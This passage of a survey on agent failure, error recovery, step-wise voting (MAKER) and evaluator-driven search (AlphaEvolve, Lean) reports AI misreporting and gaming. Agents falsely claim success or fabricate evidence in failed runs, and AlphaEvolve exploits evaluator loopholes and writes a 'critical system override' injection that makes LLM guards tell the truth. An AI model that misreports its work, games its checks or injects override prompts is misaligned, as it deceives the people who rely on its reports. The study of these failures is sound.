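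The ranking is based on judgement, because nobody reran the agents with any of these controls. The model judge's top position is especially uncertain because it assumes that the judge would use the evidence. In 60 runs, a model had that evidence in its input and didn't use it. A judge has the advantage of being prompted to look for contradictions, but early versions of the evaluator in Anthropic's app-building system found defects and still approved the work.

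Another weakness is that Claude produced all the annotations and no human has checked a sample of them, although the error origins it marked fall within one step of the human labels in 59% of the Who&When runs. The systems are also old; CaptainAgent's teams ran on GPT-4o from 2024. Almost no run changed anything outside the team, so the sample provides little evidence about failures like the renamed account.

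#### What a failure label leaves out

MAST sorts its 14 kinds of failure into three groups: problems with the specification of the task or system, with coordination between agents, and with verification. *TRACE*, by Roy Chowdhury, Acikgoz and colleagues, similarly divides failures in about 10,000 traces into failures of planning and action, of monitoring, and of evaluating the outcome. Such labels help to count problems but are less useful for choosing a check. Wang and colleagues gave the MAST label "incorrect verification" to 44 runs, but the original fault was a wrong decision in 16 of them, a fabrication in 16, a corrupted handoff in 6, a misread observation in 4 and a defective task description in 2. A verifier would have needed to check something different in each group, such as the source of a claim or the user's original question.

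#### Answers that no agent wrote

Some runs ended because of a content filter, not the agents' reasoning. While annotating Magentic-One runs, Wang and colleagues repeatedly found an error message from the model provider's filter, which had rejected the orchestrator's request to update its ledger. The loop then stopped, and the experiment's script printed a final answer that no agent had produced.

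A text search of the traces found the crash in 26 of Who&When's 58 Magentic-One runs (45%) and in none of the CaptainAgent runs. In 25 of the 26, the harness script supplied an answer. Human annotators blamed the orchestrator for 4 of these and another agent, usually the web browser, for the other 21. The blamed agent may well have made an earlier mistake, but the crash removed any chance of repairing it. Methods for finding the responsible agent therefore get credit on this benchmark for explaining answers that came from the harness script.

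### Errors that agents repair themselves

Wang and colleagues' finding that no response removed the wrong state is little evidence that agents can't recover, because it follows almost entirely from how they chose their cases. They took only failed runs, and within each run they traced a fault whose consequences reached the failure, so an error that had been fully repaired could not be included.

In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) found that agents repaired 725 of 1,403 errors (52%) across both successful and failed runs. Their dataset, ReInBench, has 1,259 traces of agents that browse the web, edit documents and spreadsheets, or work across several applications. Two models independently marked the errors, and three researchers checked every annotation. An error counted as repaired if the trace showed that the agent had removed it or found a valid way around it without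 outside help.

| Model | Tasks | Errors | Repaired by the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Computer use | 588 | 45.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Computer use | 343 | 65.9% |
| Kimi K2.5 | Computer use | 271 | 60.9% |
| GPT-5 | Web | 201 | 32.8% |

The GPT-5 runs used different agent software, and their traces had no screenshots, so some repairs may have left no visible evidence. The low rate for GPT-5 therefore may not mean that web errors are harder to repair.

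In one example, an agent looking for a flight typed "SEA" into the browser's address bar instead of the departure field. It noticed the problem one step later and took three more steps to reopen the airline's site and continue. Most repairs were quicker, with a median of two steps in computer-use tasks and three in web tasks, although the longest took 78. In 172 of the 725 cases, the agent never visibly recognised the error. For instance, it might switch back and forth between two product pages and then choose the right product.

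Repairing an error did not always save the task. Agents completed 60.0% of tasks when they repaired every error in the run, but 18.0% when they repaired only some, about the same as the 20.6% when they repaired none. One remaining error can be enough to spoil the result. Easier tasks probably also have errors that are easier to repair, which could explain part of the difference.

These completion rates show why a sample of failed runs understates how often agents recover from errors. Suppose 100 runs contain one error each, and the agent repairs the error in half of them. If 60% of the repaired runs and 20% of the others succeed, 20 repaired and 40 unrepaired runs fail. Repaired errors then make up half of all errors but only a third of those in failed runs. Counting only the error that caused each failure reduces that share to zero. In ReInBench, the average share of errors repaired was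 71.9% in successful runs and 37.8% in unsuccessful ones.

Duan and colleagues also suggest that agents learn from a repair within the same run. After one successful repair, agents repaired 76.0% of later errors of the same type and 47.5% of errors of a different type. This difference could also arise without learning, because an error type that is easy to repair once is likely to be easy to repair again.

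### Early errors and late signals in coding runs

*Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared successful and failed runs in 1,794 traces of coding agents that worked through a command line. The agents used mostly 2025 models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Of the 610 successful runs, 71% had recovered from at least one error.

For each of the 1,184 failed runs, a model drafted labels for three moments and two people decided the final labels. The decisive error came at a median of step 7, the point of no recovery at about step 12, and the first outward sign of trouble at about step 16. The median gap between the decisive error and the point of no recovery was only one step, shorter than these medians suggest, although the gap was more than ten steps in 239 runs.

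One agent using GPT-5 had to build a website inside a code repository. At step 2, its command to enter the repository's folder failed without printing anything. Since a successful command of this kind also prints nothing, the agent assumed it was in the right place. It wrote every page of the site in the wrong folder and got no error until step 23, when it tried to save the work to the repository and the system responded that there was no repository there. Printing the current folder at step 3 would have exposed the mistake.

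Zhao and colleagues place the point of no recovery in this run at step 6. "Unrecoverable" here means only that the agent did not recover after that point. At step 23, the agent could presumably still have copied the finished site into the right folder.

Successful and failed runs received visible error signals about equally often (74% and 72%), but agents responded to at least one signal in 92% of successful runs and 37% of failed runs. Timing probably explains part of this gap. For failed runs, Zhao and colleagues counted only responses before the point of no recovery, and many of those runs had shown no sign of an error by then.

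Most decisive errors (57.9%) involved information that the agent had or could have checked but ignored, forgot or misread. The largest single group, at 30.7%, was unverified assumptions. After the point of no recovery, 24% of failed runs mainly tried to repair the wrong problem, and these runs accounted for 39% of all steps wasted at this stage. Successful recoveries took a median of 5 steps, while failed attempts took a median of 12. A harness could therefore make an agent reconsider its diagnosis after a few failed repairs, though the study did not test this.

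### Retrying when the cause is hidden

A second try fixes many errors, but some recur until the agent understands their cause. *LEAF* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents 40 simulated robot-arm tasks built around causes of failure that a camera image does not reveal. For example, a key might turn only anticlockwise, or a transparent lid might cover a box. The model controlling the arm receives camera images and the arm's position. It has up to three attempts and is told whether each one succeeded only after it ends.

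On 34 of the tasks, the scene returns to its starting state after a failure, so two kinds of retry could be compared. The model either continued with its full history, including its reasoning, images and the verdict on each attempt, or was replaced by a fresh copy with no memory of those attempts.

| Model | First attempt | Within three attempts, no memory | Within three attempts, history kept |
|---|---|---|---|
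| GPT-6 Astra | 45% | 62% | 86% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 44% | 58% | 79% |

Without memory of its earlier attempts, GPT-6 Astra solved 62% of tasks within three attempts. With a 55% failure rate per attempt, it would have reached 1 − 0.55³, or 83%, if every task were equally hard and retries were independent. It fell short because fresh copies tended to repeat the same mistake. When given its history, the model could rule out approaches that had already failed.

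This result is compatible with the running-sum experiments. A wrong total in an agent's history contains no clue to the right one, but if a key doesn't turn clockwise, that is a reason to try turning it the other way. The robot's scene had also been reset, so the earlier failure left no damage.

In most first-attempt successes, the agent made an error and repaired it. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on the first attempt in 50.0% of runs across all 40 tasks, but only 6.7% of runs were free of errors. Poor diagnosis held the best models back. When fresh agents learned the hidden cause of a failed attempt, recovery rose from 29% to 71% for GPT-6 Astra and from 43% to 93% for Claude Opus 5.5. Without that help, GPT and Opus models that missed the cause blamed a movement error about half the time and adjusted the speed, force or distance.

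The agents also undid finished work. In 13 tasks with recorded intermediate goals, GPT-6 Astra undid a completed step in about half of its attempts, for example by knocking a placed block off its mark while closing a lid. The models that Xie and colleagues analysed restored everything they had undone in at most about a third of such attempts. Agents seldom checked a goal again after marking it as done in their plan, much like the agents in the restored-world experiments that skipped slots their record showed as filled.

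### Errors that look like successes

The robot agents often dismissed a correct suspicion that something had gone wrong. On two tasks with failures that were hard to see, agents claimed success in 85% of failed attempts. In 69% of the false claims by GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, the agent had noticed something odd and explained it away. In one task, Opus 5.5 had to put cubes in a box that was covered by a transparent lid. When the arm stopped too early, the agent decided that the cube had touched the bottom of the box and released it. It later reported that placement was verified, although both cubes were lying on the lid. Asking Opus 5.5 to verify every part of the goal raised success only from 0% to 13%, compared with 88% when it knew the cause.

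In the coding traces, the agent claimed success with fabricated evidence in 26% of failed runs, and 84% of the fabrication began at or after the point of no recovery. An agent's closing message is therefore least reliable when a run has gone wrong, so a harness should test the result separately.

Dokme, Avsian and Heck (2026), in *SecondChance*, studied errors that give the agent even less warning. They collected 129 saved states from just after an agent had made a harmful change to stored data. An agent might have switched on roaming for the wrong phone line and received a normal success message. Twelve models then continued from these states with four levels of help. To recover completely, a model had to correct the error, finish the task and leave other protected data intact. In tasks with a simulated user, it also had to tell the user about the error, among other requirements.

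| Model and outcome | No help | Told of an error | Told where it is | Given a repair plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1-sol, error corrected | 21% | 21% | 27% | 43% |
| GPT-6.1-sol, complete recovery | 16% | 15% | 16% | 27% |
| All models, error corrected | 2% | 2% | 2% | 11% |
| All models, complete recovery | 2% | 2% | 2% | 5% |

These rates are far below the 52% in ReInBench for several reasons. Ten of the twelve models are open-weight, and some are small. The models usually had to continue from another model's history. A typing mistake in a browser also tends to show in the next screenshot, but a change to the wrong account may never appear again. In addition, 15 of the errors were impossible to fix, and Dokme and colleagues could not establish a fix for another 57. On the fixable errors from the two environments where GPT-6.1-sol ran, the best model completed 54% of recoveries with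 a plan.

Task scores can miss this kind of damage. Among the open-weight models' continuations in AppWorld, the simulated apps from the restored-world experiments, 84 passed the task's own tests, but 40 of those still contained the original error, including some duplicate payments. With a repair plan, 84 runs in one environment corrected the error at some point, but 13 of them later reversed the correction.

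Dokme and colleagues also examined 30 traces state by state to see how long a fix remained possible. In nine, they could identify exactly when a fix became impossible, and each time it was at the erroneous action itself. In 14 others, the error was still fixable at the end. This does not conflict with Zhao and colleagues' median window of one step, which measures what agents did rather than what was still possible. Errors that immediately become impossible to fix need a check before the action, while many others can wait for a later check.

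### When to intervene

An agent repairs half of its errors without help, so interrupting it after every error would waste effort, but waiting lets the other errors spread. Duan and colleagues tried to predict, when an error occurs, whether the agent will repair it. Their method, ReCoF, combines classifiers trained on earlier errors with a language model's assessment of the current one. ReCoF uses the task and up to five recent steps as input.

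| Agent's model | Lasting errors that ReCoF identified | Correct among its predictions of a lasting error |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 75% | 70% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 64% | 72% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 59% | 71% |

About three in ten interventions would thus have gone to errors that the agent was going to fix anyway. The predictor also started from errors that annotators had already found with access to the whole trace. Duan and colleagues carried out no interventions.

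Finding the error in a live run is harder. Zhao and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 the first part of coding traces and asked whether the run had passed the point of no recovery. It identified 18.2% of the runs that had when given only the task's name, and 28.8% when also given the task's requirements. Its alarms were correct 82% of the time, but it flagged fewer than 9% of failures before the point of no recovery. The requirements helped most with errors that can't be detected without them. Detection of ignored requirements rose from 3% to 22%, while detection of environment problems, which show in the agent's behaviour, rose only from 38% to 42%.

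The content of an intervention matters as well as its timing. In SecondChance, telling a model that something was wrong, or where, made almost no difference for most models. A plan that described the error and a way to undo it raised corrections from 2% to 11% across all models. Notes in the restored-world experiments also helped only when they gave the right item. A warning is therefore of limited use unless the system can also supply the correct value, the likely cause or a way to undo the error.

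When the cause of a failure is unknown, a harness can still make the agent look for it. Xie and colleagues wrote a set of instructions, LEAF-Lite, that tells the robot agent to test its assumptions with small reversible movements and to recheck earlier goals after completing each new one. After a failed attempt, the agent has to note the facts and change at least one important physical choice; small adjustments of speed or force don't count. With GPT-6.1-sol, success within three attempts rose from 75.0% to 90.0%, with about 30% fewer tokens. First-attempt success rose less, from 47.5% to 52.5%. Xie and colleagues based the instructions on failures they studied on the same 40 tasks, so the gain on unfamiliar tasks may be smaller.

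## Voting at every step: a million-step task without an error

Agents repair some of their own errors but miss many others. An alternative is to stop errors at the step where they occur, before a later step can use them. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes MAKER, a system that used this approach to solve a puzzle of 1,048,575 moves without a mistake.

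The Towers of Hanoi puzzle has three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player has to move the stack to the third peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. This takes at least 2ᴰ − 1 moves for *D* disks, or 1,048,575 moves for 20 disks. When leading models of 2025 had to produce the whole solution themselves, they usually solved the puzzle with five or six disks (31 or 63 moves), but their success rate fell to zero with more disks. Even at 99.9% accuracy per move, a million-move run without voting would be practically certain to fail.

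### One move per call

MAKER makes a separate model call for each move. The call includes the rules of the puzzle, a procedure for choosing moves, the previous move and the current position of the disks. Under the procedure, if the previous move did not involve the smallest disk, the model should move that disk one peg clockwise. Otherwise it should make the only legal move that leaves the smallest disk where it is. The model returns a move and the resulting position, which are used in the next call. The reasoning in earlier replies isn't passed on, so mistakes in it can't influence later reasoning.

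MAKER makes several calls for the same move and counts their answers as votes. It accepts an answer as soon as it has *k* more votes than any other. Two answers match only if both the move and the new position are identical.

MAKER also discards replies that are too long or in the wrong format, and makes a new call instead of trying to repair them. Meyerson and colleagues call this red-flagging.

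### Why a lead of a few votes is enough

Suppose each call is right with probability *p*, independently of the others, and all wrong calls give the same wrong answer. The second assumption is pessimistic, because the right answer wins more easily when wrong votes are split among several answers.

Take any sequence of votes that ends with the right answer *k* votes ahead. If it contains *w* wrong votes, it must contain *w* + *k* right ones, so its probability is

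*p*ʷ⁺ᵏ (1 − *p*)ʷ

Turning every right vote into a wrong one, and every wrong vote into a right one, gives a sequence in which the wrong answer wins. Its probability is

(1 − *p*)ʷ⁺ᵏ *p*ʷ

The first probability is (*p*/(1 − *p*))ᵏ times the second, whatever the value of *w*. Every win for the right answer has a mirror image of this kind, so the total chances of the two answers have the same ratio. One of them must eventually win, so the two chances add up to 1. The chance that the vote is right is therefore

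*P* = 1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)ᵏ)

A run of *s* steps succeeds with probability *P*ˢ. The results below are for 1,048,575 steps and calls that are right 99% of the time.

| Lead required (*k*) | Chance of a wrong vote at one step | Chance that the whole run succeeds | Average votes per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | practically 0 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1 in 9,802 | practically 0 | 2.04 |
| 3 | 1 in 970,300 | 34% | 3.06 |
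| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 99% | 4.08 |

Raising the required lead from three votes to four makes a wrong step about 99 times less likely and takes about one more call per step. A lead of five would therefore give the same 99% chance of success on a task 99 times as long, about 104 million steps, with 25% more calls per step than a lead of four. The required lead grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, *s*, and total cost grows in proportion to *s* ln *s*. The calls for one step can run at the same time, so the waiting time grows only in proportion to *s*.

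The same reasoning favours small steps. If one call had to produce *m* moves, its vote would be right only if every move was. In the cost formula, this multiplies the cost per move by 1/*p*ᵐ⁻¹. At 99% accuracy per move, that factor is about 2.7 for calls of 100 moves and about 23,000 for calls of 1,000.

### The run

Meyerson and colleagues chose the model by testing candidates on a random sample of moves and estimating how much each would cost to run with a 95% chance of completing the puzzle. Small models without built-in reasoning made about as few errors as more advanced reasoning models. Of the proprietary models, o3-mini made the fewest errors and gpt-4.1-nano had the lowest price per token, but gpt-4.1-mini had the lowest expected cost for the whole run, saving thousands of dollars over the others. The open model gpt-oss-20B would have been cheaper still, at $0.05 per million input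 tokens and $0.20 per million output tokens, but the researchers used gpt-4.1-mini because OpenAI's service was more dependable than the open model's host. Cognizant (2025), whose AI lab built MAKER, singles out gpt-4.1-mini and gpt-oss-20B for their reliability per dollar.

The run accepted an answer once it led by three votes, and it limited each reply to 750 tokens. The first call for each move used temperature 0, which makes a model choose its most likely words, and later calls used 0.1, which adds a little randomness. Each move needed at least three calls, so the run made more than 3.1 million in total. The number of undecided moves fell exponentially after the third round of voting, so nearly all the calls came in the first three rounds.

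Every accepted move was right. Short replies had an error rate on the order of one in 1,000, and at exactly that rate the formula gives a 99.9% chance of success with a lead of three votes. The perfect run fits this prediction, but one run isn't enough to estimate how often such runs would fail.

### Moves on which errors repeat

The formula treats all moves as equally hard. Before the full run, Meyerson and colleagues tested gpt-4.1-mini twice on the same 10,000 random moves, and it got none of them wrong both times. This is limited evidence that errors are independent, because by the usual statistical rule of thumb, zero cases in a sample of 10,000 is still compatible with a true rate of 3 in 10,000, or about 300 such moves in the full puzzle.

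If errors in the full run had been independent, the first two votes would both have been wrong on at most one or two moves. The actual number was much higher when the researchers counted long replies and repaired badly formatted ones. Red-flagging, which discards both kinds of reply, brought it down. Accuracy dropped to around 90% in replies longer than about 700 tokens. In one reply, the model tried to move disk 2 from underneath disk 1. It found three supposedly legal moves where the procedure should have left only one, and repeated the same reasoning until it reached the 2,048-token limit that applied in the first two rounds.

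The format test was also partly a deterministic check on the content, because it accepted a position only if each of the 20 disks appeared exactly once. It did not test whether the disks were in a legal order.

That omission mattered at move 10,241, which took 18 votes. The wrong replies read the list for one peg from the wrong end, mistook disk 14 at the bottom for the top disk, and put disk 13 on it. Some wrote disk 13 at one end of the list and some at the other, so the wrong votes split between two answers and the right one eventually won. Both wrong answers left a larger disk on top of a smaller one, so a few lines of code comparing neighbouring disks would have rejected them without a vote. *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026), a theoretical study, makes a similar distinction between MAKER's random repetition and deterministic checks.

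### What the task provides

The procedure in the prompt is a complete algorithm, and a short program could follow it without any model calls. Meyerson and colleagues accept this criticism. They use the puzzle to measure how reliably models carry out a known plan, and leave inventing plans to later work. Three months before MAKER, during an earlier debate about the puzzle, Brooker (2025) argued in *LLMs as Parts of Systems* that the more important question was whether systems built with language models could solve it, and that they clearly could, since a coding tool can write the program.

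MAKER is therefore useful in practice for tasks where each step needs a model but has an answer short and exact enough to compare. Such tasks also need a correct plan, because voting can't correct a fault that all the calls share. For example, the procedure in the prompt works only for an even number of disks. With 19 disks, every call could follow it perfectly and every vote could be unanimous, but the tower would still end up on the wrong peg.

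In a small follow-up, Meyerson and colleagues let the system make its own plan. Agents repeatedly split a multiplication into two simpler problems and a way to combine the results, and other agents voted on the split and on the answers. With gpt-4.1-mini and enough votes, the system solved every product of two five-digit numbers and 95% of those with six-digit numbers. These answers are still exact numbers, so they are easy to compare.

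### When the wrong answer is more likely

Voting favours whichever answer is most likely. If *p* is below 0.5 in the two-answer case, requiring a larger lead makes the wrong answer more likely to win. Chen, Davis and colleagues showed this problem in *Are More LM Calls All You Need?* (2024), using simple majority votes and GPT-3.5, which is now several generations old. In one test, the model had to decide whether evidence supported a claim, refuted it, was conflicting or was insufficient. On one claim, a single call gave the right verdict 34% of the time and the same wrong verdict 56% of the time. With enough votes, the wrong verdict wins almost every time. Under MAKER's rule, requiring a lead of three would lower the chance of the right verdict to about 18%, ignoring the less common answers.

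Across all 500 claims in that test, accuracy first rose and then fell as the number of calls grew. A mixture of easy and hard questions can explain this. Suppose each question has two possible answers, and a single call is right 85% of the time on easy questions, which make up 60% of the total, and 40% of the time on hard ones. Overall accuracy is 67% with one call, 70.4% with a majority of three, and 71.1% with a majority of five. With more votes, accuracy declines towards 60%, because the majority becomes almost always right on easy questions and almost always wrong on hard ones.

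*Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) extends the result to any number of answers. In the long run, the right answer wins if it is more likely than any other single answer, even if it gets less than half the votes.

#### A puzzle with a few hard moves

*LEAD*, by Pushkin and Abbé, tested one call per move and lead-by-3 voting on another puzzle, Checkers Jumping. The player must swap a row of red checkers with a row of blue ones by sliding and jumping, and the prompt again contained the winning strategy. OpenAI's o4-mini solved the 143-move version in 14% of runs without voting and 76% with it, but voting stopped working on slightly longer versions.

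| Moves required | Lead-by-3 voting | LEAD's own method |
|---|---|---|
| 143 | 76% | 100% |
| 168 | 16% | 56% |
| 195 | 0% | 76% |

GPT-5.2 showed an even sharper drop with voting, from 100% of runs at 224 moves to 0% at 255.

The cause was a small number of hard moves. In Towers of Hanoi with up to 12 disks, o4-mini's error rate was at most 8% on every move. In the checkers puzzle, the model got most moves right almost every time, but it got a few wrong more than half the time, usually in the same way.

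Average accuracy hides this problem. Suppose that 194 of 195 moves are always right, and that on the remaining move the model is right 40% of the time and otherwise always gives the same wrong answer. The average accuracy is 99.7%, and if every move had that accuracy, lead-by-3 voting would almost never fail. Here it succeeds in only 23% of runs, compared with 40% for a single call per move. Requiring a lead of ten lowers the success rate of voting to less than 2%. A developer who estimates *p* from a random sample of steps may therefore get a high estimate for a system that usually fails.

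Pushkin and Abbé's method accepts a move if all the single-move answers agree. If they disagree, the model looks ahead by generating sequences of eight moves, some starting from the current position and some from the one before, and the method uses those sequences to vote on the next move. Looking ahead can expose a mistake that is not obvious from one move, and GPT-5.2 sometimes got a hard move right when it started from an earlier position. On the 195-move puzzle, the method used about 7.0 million tokens per solution, compared with 1.5 million for plain voting.

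Their comparison left out red-flagging, so it does not fully test MAKER. The researchers doubt that red-flagging would catch errors that a model makes consistently. But on the hardest moves, o4-mini mostly omitted a checker from a long row of the same colour, while GPT-5.2 added one. A test like MAKER's, which counts the pieces, would reject boards with either error. Nobody has shown whether the right answer would then win the vote.

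### Votes that share a cause

The errors in the checkers results can also be described as correlated. When two calls attempt the same hard move, both are likely to fail, so the second vote adds little new information. This is true even if the calls are random and independent once the move is fixed, because the move's difficulty affects them all.

A shared history can have the same effect. This may explain why voting helped so little in the running-sum study, even when Sinha and colleagues sampled Gemma 3 12B enough times per turn to match the tokens it used when reasoning step by step. All the samples for one turn were generated from the same history, including any earlier wrong totals, so they probably tended to fail together. MAKER's calls included no such history, and each produced written reasoning before its answer. Sinha and colleagues did not measure how often the samples shared an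 error, so this explanation is unproven.

*Odds Law* (2026) gives a formula for the loss. If the average correlation between votes is *γ*, then *n* votes are worth about as much as

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*γ*)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.1, a thousand votes are worth about ten. Correlation only slows voting down if the right answer keeps a majority under every shared influence. It sets a permanent limit if some influences, such as a hard move or a misleading document, push accuracy below one half.

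Using several models can help if they make different mistakes. On the checkers puzzle, the models mostly struggled with different moves, which suggests that a mixed group might do better. However, *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) suggests that shared mistakes can limit this benefit. It measured how often open models from different families failed together, and put these correlations into a simplified model of voters with 80% accuracy. Even with unlimited voters, between 21% and 90% of a single agent's errors remained, depending on the pair of models, so the 20% error rate would fall to between about 4% and 18%.

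### Less regular work

Many real tasks don't divide into a known list of small steps. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents on long tasks, concludes that dividing a task more finely does not always help, because the guidance for a step may not fit what the step turns out to involve. This can't happen in Towers of Hanoi, since every position follows from the one before.

Voting also works badly when correct answers can take different forms. Two correct programs may have almost no lines in common, so an exact comparison counts them as different answers. In *DIANOIA* (2026), voting over five samples improved results by only 2.0 percentage points on a programming benchmark and 0.5 points on a benchmark of function calls. DIANOIA's method relies on feedback from running the candidates instead of counting matches.

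Agents that operate apps from screenshots have a narrower choice of actions, but voting has done little for them either. *Bel* (2026) compared majority voting with a method in which a decision model scores the proposed actions. Averaged over six test sets, scoring helped more as the number of samples rose to eight, while voting helped little. In two cases that the study examines, voting chose the same wrong action that the agent had chosen first. Each action sounded reasonable in words, and only the screen showed that it was wrong. In one live task, the agent was about to press Submit before ticking a word it had to select. The decision model gave that action a low score, so the agent ticked the word first and completed the task.

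## Generators with automatic checkers: evolved programs and formal proofs

Voting keeps the most common answer. If ordinary code can test an answer directly, a system can keep the best one instead, even if it came up only once. The system can then tolerate a generator that is wrong most of the time, but a flawed test can still let a bad answer through.

### How AlphaEvolve selects programs

AlphaEvolve, an agent that Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, improves a program by changing it many times and building on the changes that work. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe its loop. The user provides a starting program, which can be very basic, and an evaluator, which is code that runs a program and scores the result. The harness then repeats five steps:

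1. It selects a parent program and several other earlier programs from a database.
2. It writes a prompt containing these programs, their scores and the instructions for the task.
3. A language model proposes a change, usually as a passage of old code and the new code that should replace it.
4. The harness applies the change, and the evaluator runs and scores the new program.
5. The new program enters the database with its score and can seed later prompts if it did well.

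Suppose the task is to find the largest graph (a network of points and connecting lines) with a certain property. The evaluator runs the program to get a graph, checks that the graph has the property, and returns the graph's size as the score.

Most bad proposals have no further effect. A program that crashes or produces an invalid graph scores badly, so it is unlikely to appear in a later prompt. The evaluator can also run a few small tests first and drop programs that fail them before it runs the tests that need more compute. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes a setup in which only top-ranked correct programs return to the database.

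In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems. They mostly had it evolve search programs, each with a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to improve on the best solution so far. One model call can thus lead to tests of millions of candidates. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), AlphaEvolve slightly improved on the best known result for 23 problems, matched it for 36 and fell short on the other eight.

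### Errors that the search selects for

An evaluator that overrates one kind of wrong answer has the opposite effect. Suppose one proposal in 1,000 exploits such an error. A system that makes a single call has a 0.1% chance of using a bad result, but a search over 5,000 independent proposals has a 99.3% chance of including at least one (1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰). If the error inflates the score enough, that proposal wins, whereas in a vote it would lose because such answers are rare. Later proposals then build on the winning proposal.

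Georgiev and colleagues report several loopholes of this kind. In the first problem they tried, AlphaEvolve proposed a function, and the evaluator computed its score from numerical estimates of the function's integrals. AlphaEvolve always ended up with highly irregular functions that exploited errors in these estimates to get impossibly high scores. The researchers would now allow only step functions with fixed step widths, because code can calculate their integrals exactly.

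Another problem is to find how few triangles a large graph can contain, given its share of all possible edges. AlphaEvolve had to propose 100 graphs. The evaluator plotted each graph's share of edges on the horizontal axis and its share of triangles on the vertical axis, joined neighbouring points with straight lines, and gave higher scores for a smaller area underneath. But the curve of true minimums bulges upwards in places, so a straight line can pass below it, where no graph exists.

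For example, a graph with half of all possible edges can have no triangles, while one with two-thirds of the edges must have at least two-ninths of all possible triangles. Halfway between the two, at 7/12 of the edges, the straight line gives a triangle share of 0.111, but the true minimum is about 0.119. AlphaEvolve placed its graphs so that the straight lines between them left out as much of the area under the true curve as possible, and it got a smaller area than the correct solution.

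To fix this, the researchers changed the evaluator to use only what each graph proves. If a graph has edge share *ρ* and triangle share *t*, then the minimum is at most *t* for any smaller edge share, and at most

*t* + 3(*ρ*′ − *ρ*)

for a larger edge share *ρ*′. In the example, this gives an upper limit of 0.222 at 7/12. The new score can overestimate the area but can't underestimate it, and with this score AlphaEvolve converged to the correct curve.

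Georgiev and colleagues were similarly cautious with a puzzle about the largest solid that can pass through a corridor with two turns. Their evaluator counted only the parts of the solid that it could prove stayed inside the corridor throughout the journey. This gave AlphaEvolve's solid a volume of at least 1.81, though they estimate the true volume at 1.84. Both figures exceed their estimates of 1.74 and 1.77 for two earlier candidates.

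#### Language models inside the evaluator

Two of the experiments used cheap language models as part of the evaluator. In one, programs had to identify a hidden function and could query a model that had the function and instructions not to reveal it. The best programs sent queries that made the model write out the function in its reply. The researchers then limited the model to "yes" or "no", which stopped the leak, but the model often answered incorrectly.

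In the other experiment, programs had to question three guards, some of whom might lie, to find a door with a $110 prize. AlphaEvolve soon found questions that would guarantee the prize if the guards followed their rules. But the models playing the guards misunderstood these convoluted questions, so the strategy earned only $83 on average. AlphaEvolve eventually produced a message that announced a "critical system override" and ordered the guard to tell the truth, which earned the full $110. The evaluator therefore scored a correct solution below one that broke the rules of the puzzle.

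#### Choosing what to score

A score can also be accurate but cover too few cases. For a tiling problem from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, Georgiev and colleagues asked for a program that worked on a square grid of any size, but tested it only on perfect-square sizes, such as 25 or 36. The resulting program was optimal for those sizes but inconsistent for others.

*Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (2026) leaves it to mathematicians to design scores that reflect the intended mathematics. The time this takes varies. Georgiev and colleagues usually needed no more than a few hours to set up a problem. Many of their 67 problems came from the literature with a precise quantity to maximise or minimise, which probably helped. By contrast, *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who spent many months finding the hidden constraints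 that led AlphaEvolve to valid solutions.

### How Lean checks a proof

An evaluator can confirm that a particular graph has a property, but showing that a pattern holds for infinitely many cases requires a proof. Models can write proofs in ordinary language, but a single wrong step can invalidate everything after it. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard told Fortune (2026) that models tend to fill gaps with plausible text.

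Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs that a computer can check. Each step of a proof applies a rule of logic, a definition or an earlier theorem, and a small program called the kernel checks that the step produces the claimed result.

Suppose a model tries to use the lemma (an intermediate result) that every prime number is odd. A reader of an ordinary proof might overlook the exception, 2. In Lean, the model has to prove the lemma before relying on it, and it can't, because the lemma is false for 2. Anything that depends on the lemma also remains unproved.

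A model could still get around this in ways that a harness has to detect. Lean accepts the word "sorry" in place of a missing proof, with a warning. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) describes *LeanMarathon*, a system that formalised seven theorems related to Erdős problems (questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős) without leaving any such gaps. A model could also add the false lemma as an axiom, which Lean can list, or as an assumption of the final theorem, where anyone who reads the statement can see it.

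If a model makes thousands of attempts at a proof, the search favours attempts that exploit errors in the checker, as in AlphaEvolve. But the same kernel checks every proof, and people have tested it for years, whereas an AlphaEvolve user often writes a new evaluator for each problem.

#### From a pattern to a proof

Georgiev and colleagues combined both kinds of check in their work on Kakeya sets. They used a cube of points with *p* points along each side, where *p* is prime. A line that leaves one side of the cube re-enters at the opposite side. A Kakeya set is a set of these points that contains a full line in every direction, and the aim is to find one with as few points as possible.

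AlphaEvolve found a construction that scored well for many primes. Deep Think, a Google reasoning system, then derived a formula for its size when *p* leaves a remainder of 1 after division by 4:

¼*p*³ + ⅞*p*² − ⅛

For *p* = 5, this gives 53 of the cube's 125 points, which agrees with a direct count. The researchers compared such formulas with the actual sizes for several primes. This made the accompanying proofs more credible, but it could not cover every prime. To be certain, they had another Google system, AlphaProof, translate Deep Think's proof into Lean.

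In four dimensions, the proof was too hard for AlphaProof. The proof also gave only an approximate formula, so the researchers could not test it against exact counts and had to check the proof by hand. Formal proof has advanced considerably since that 2025 work. In August 2026, OpenAI released AI results on ten open problems, all with Lean proofs, according to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026).

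#### Whether the theorem says what people meant

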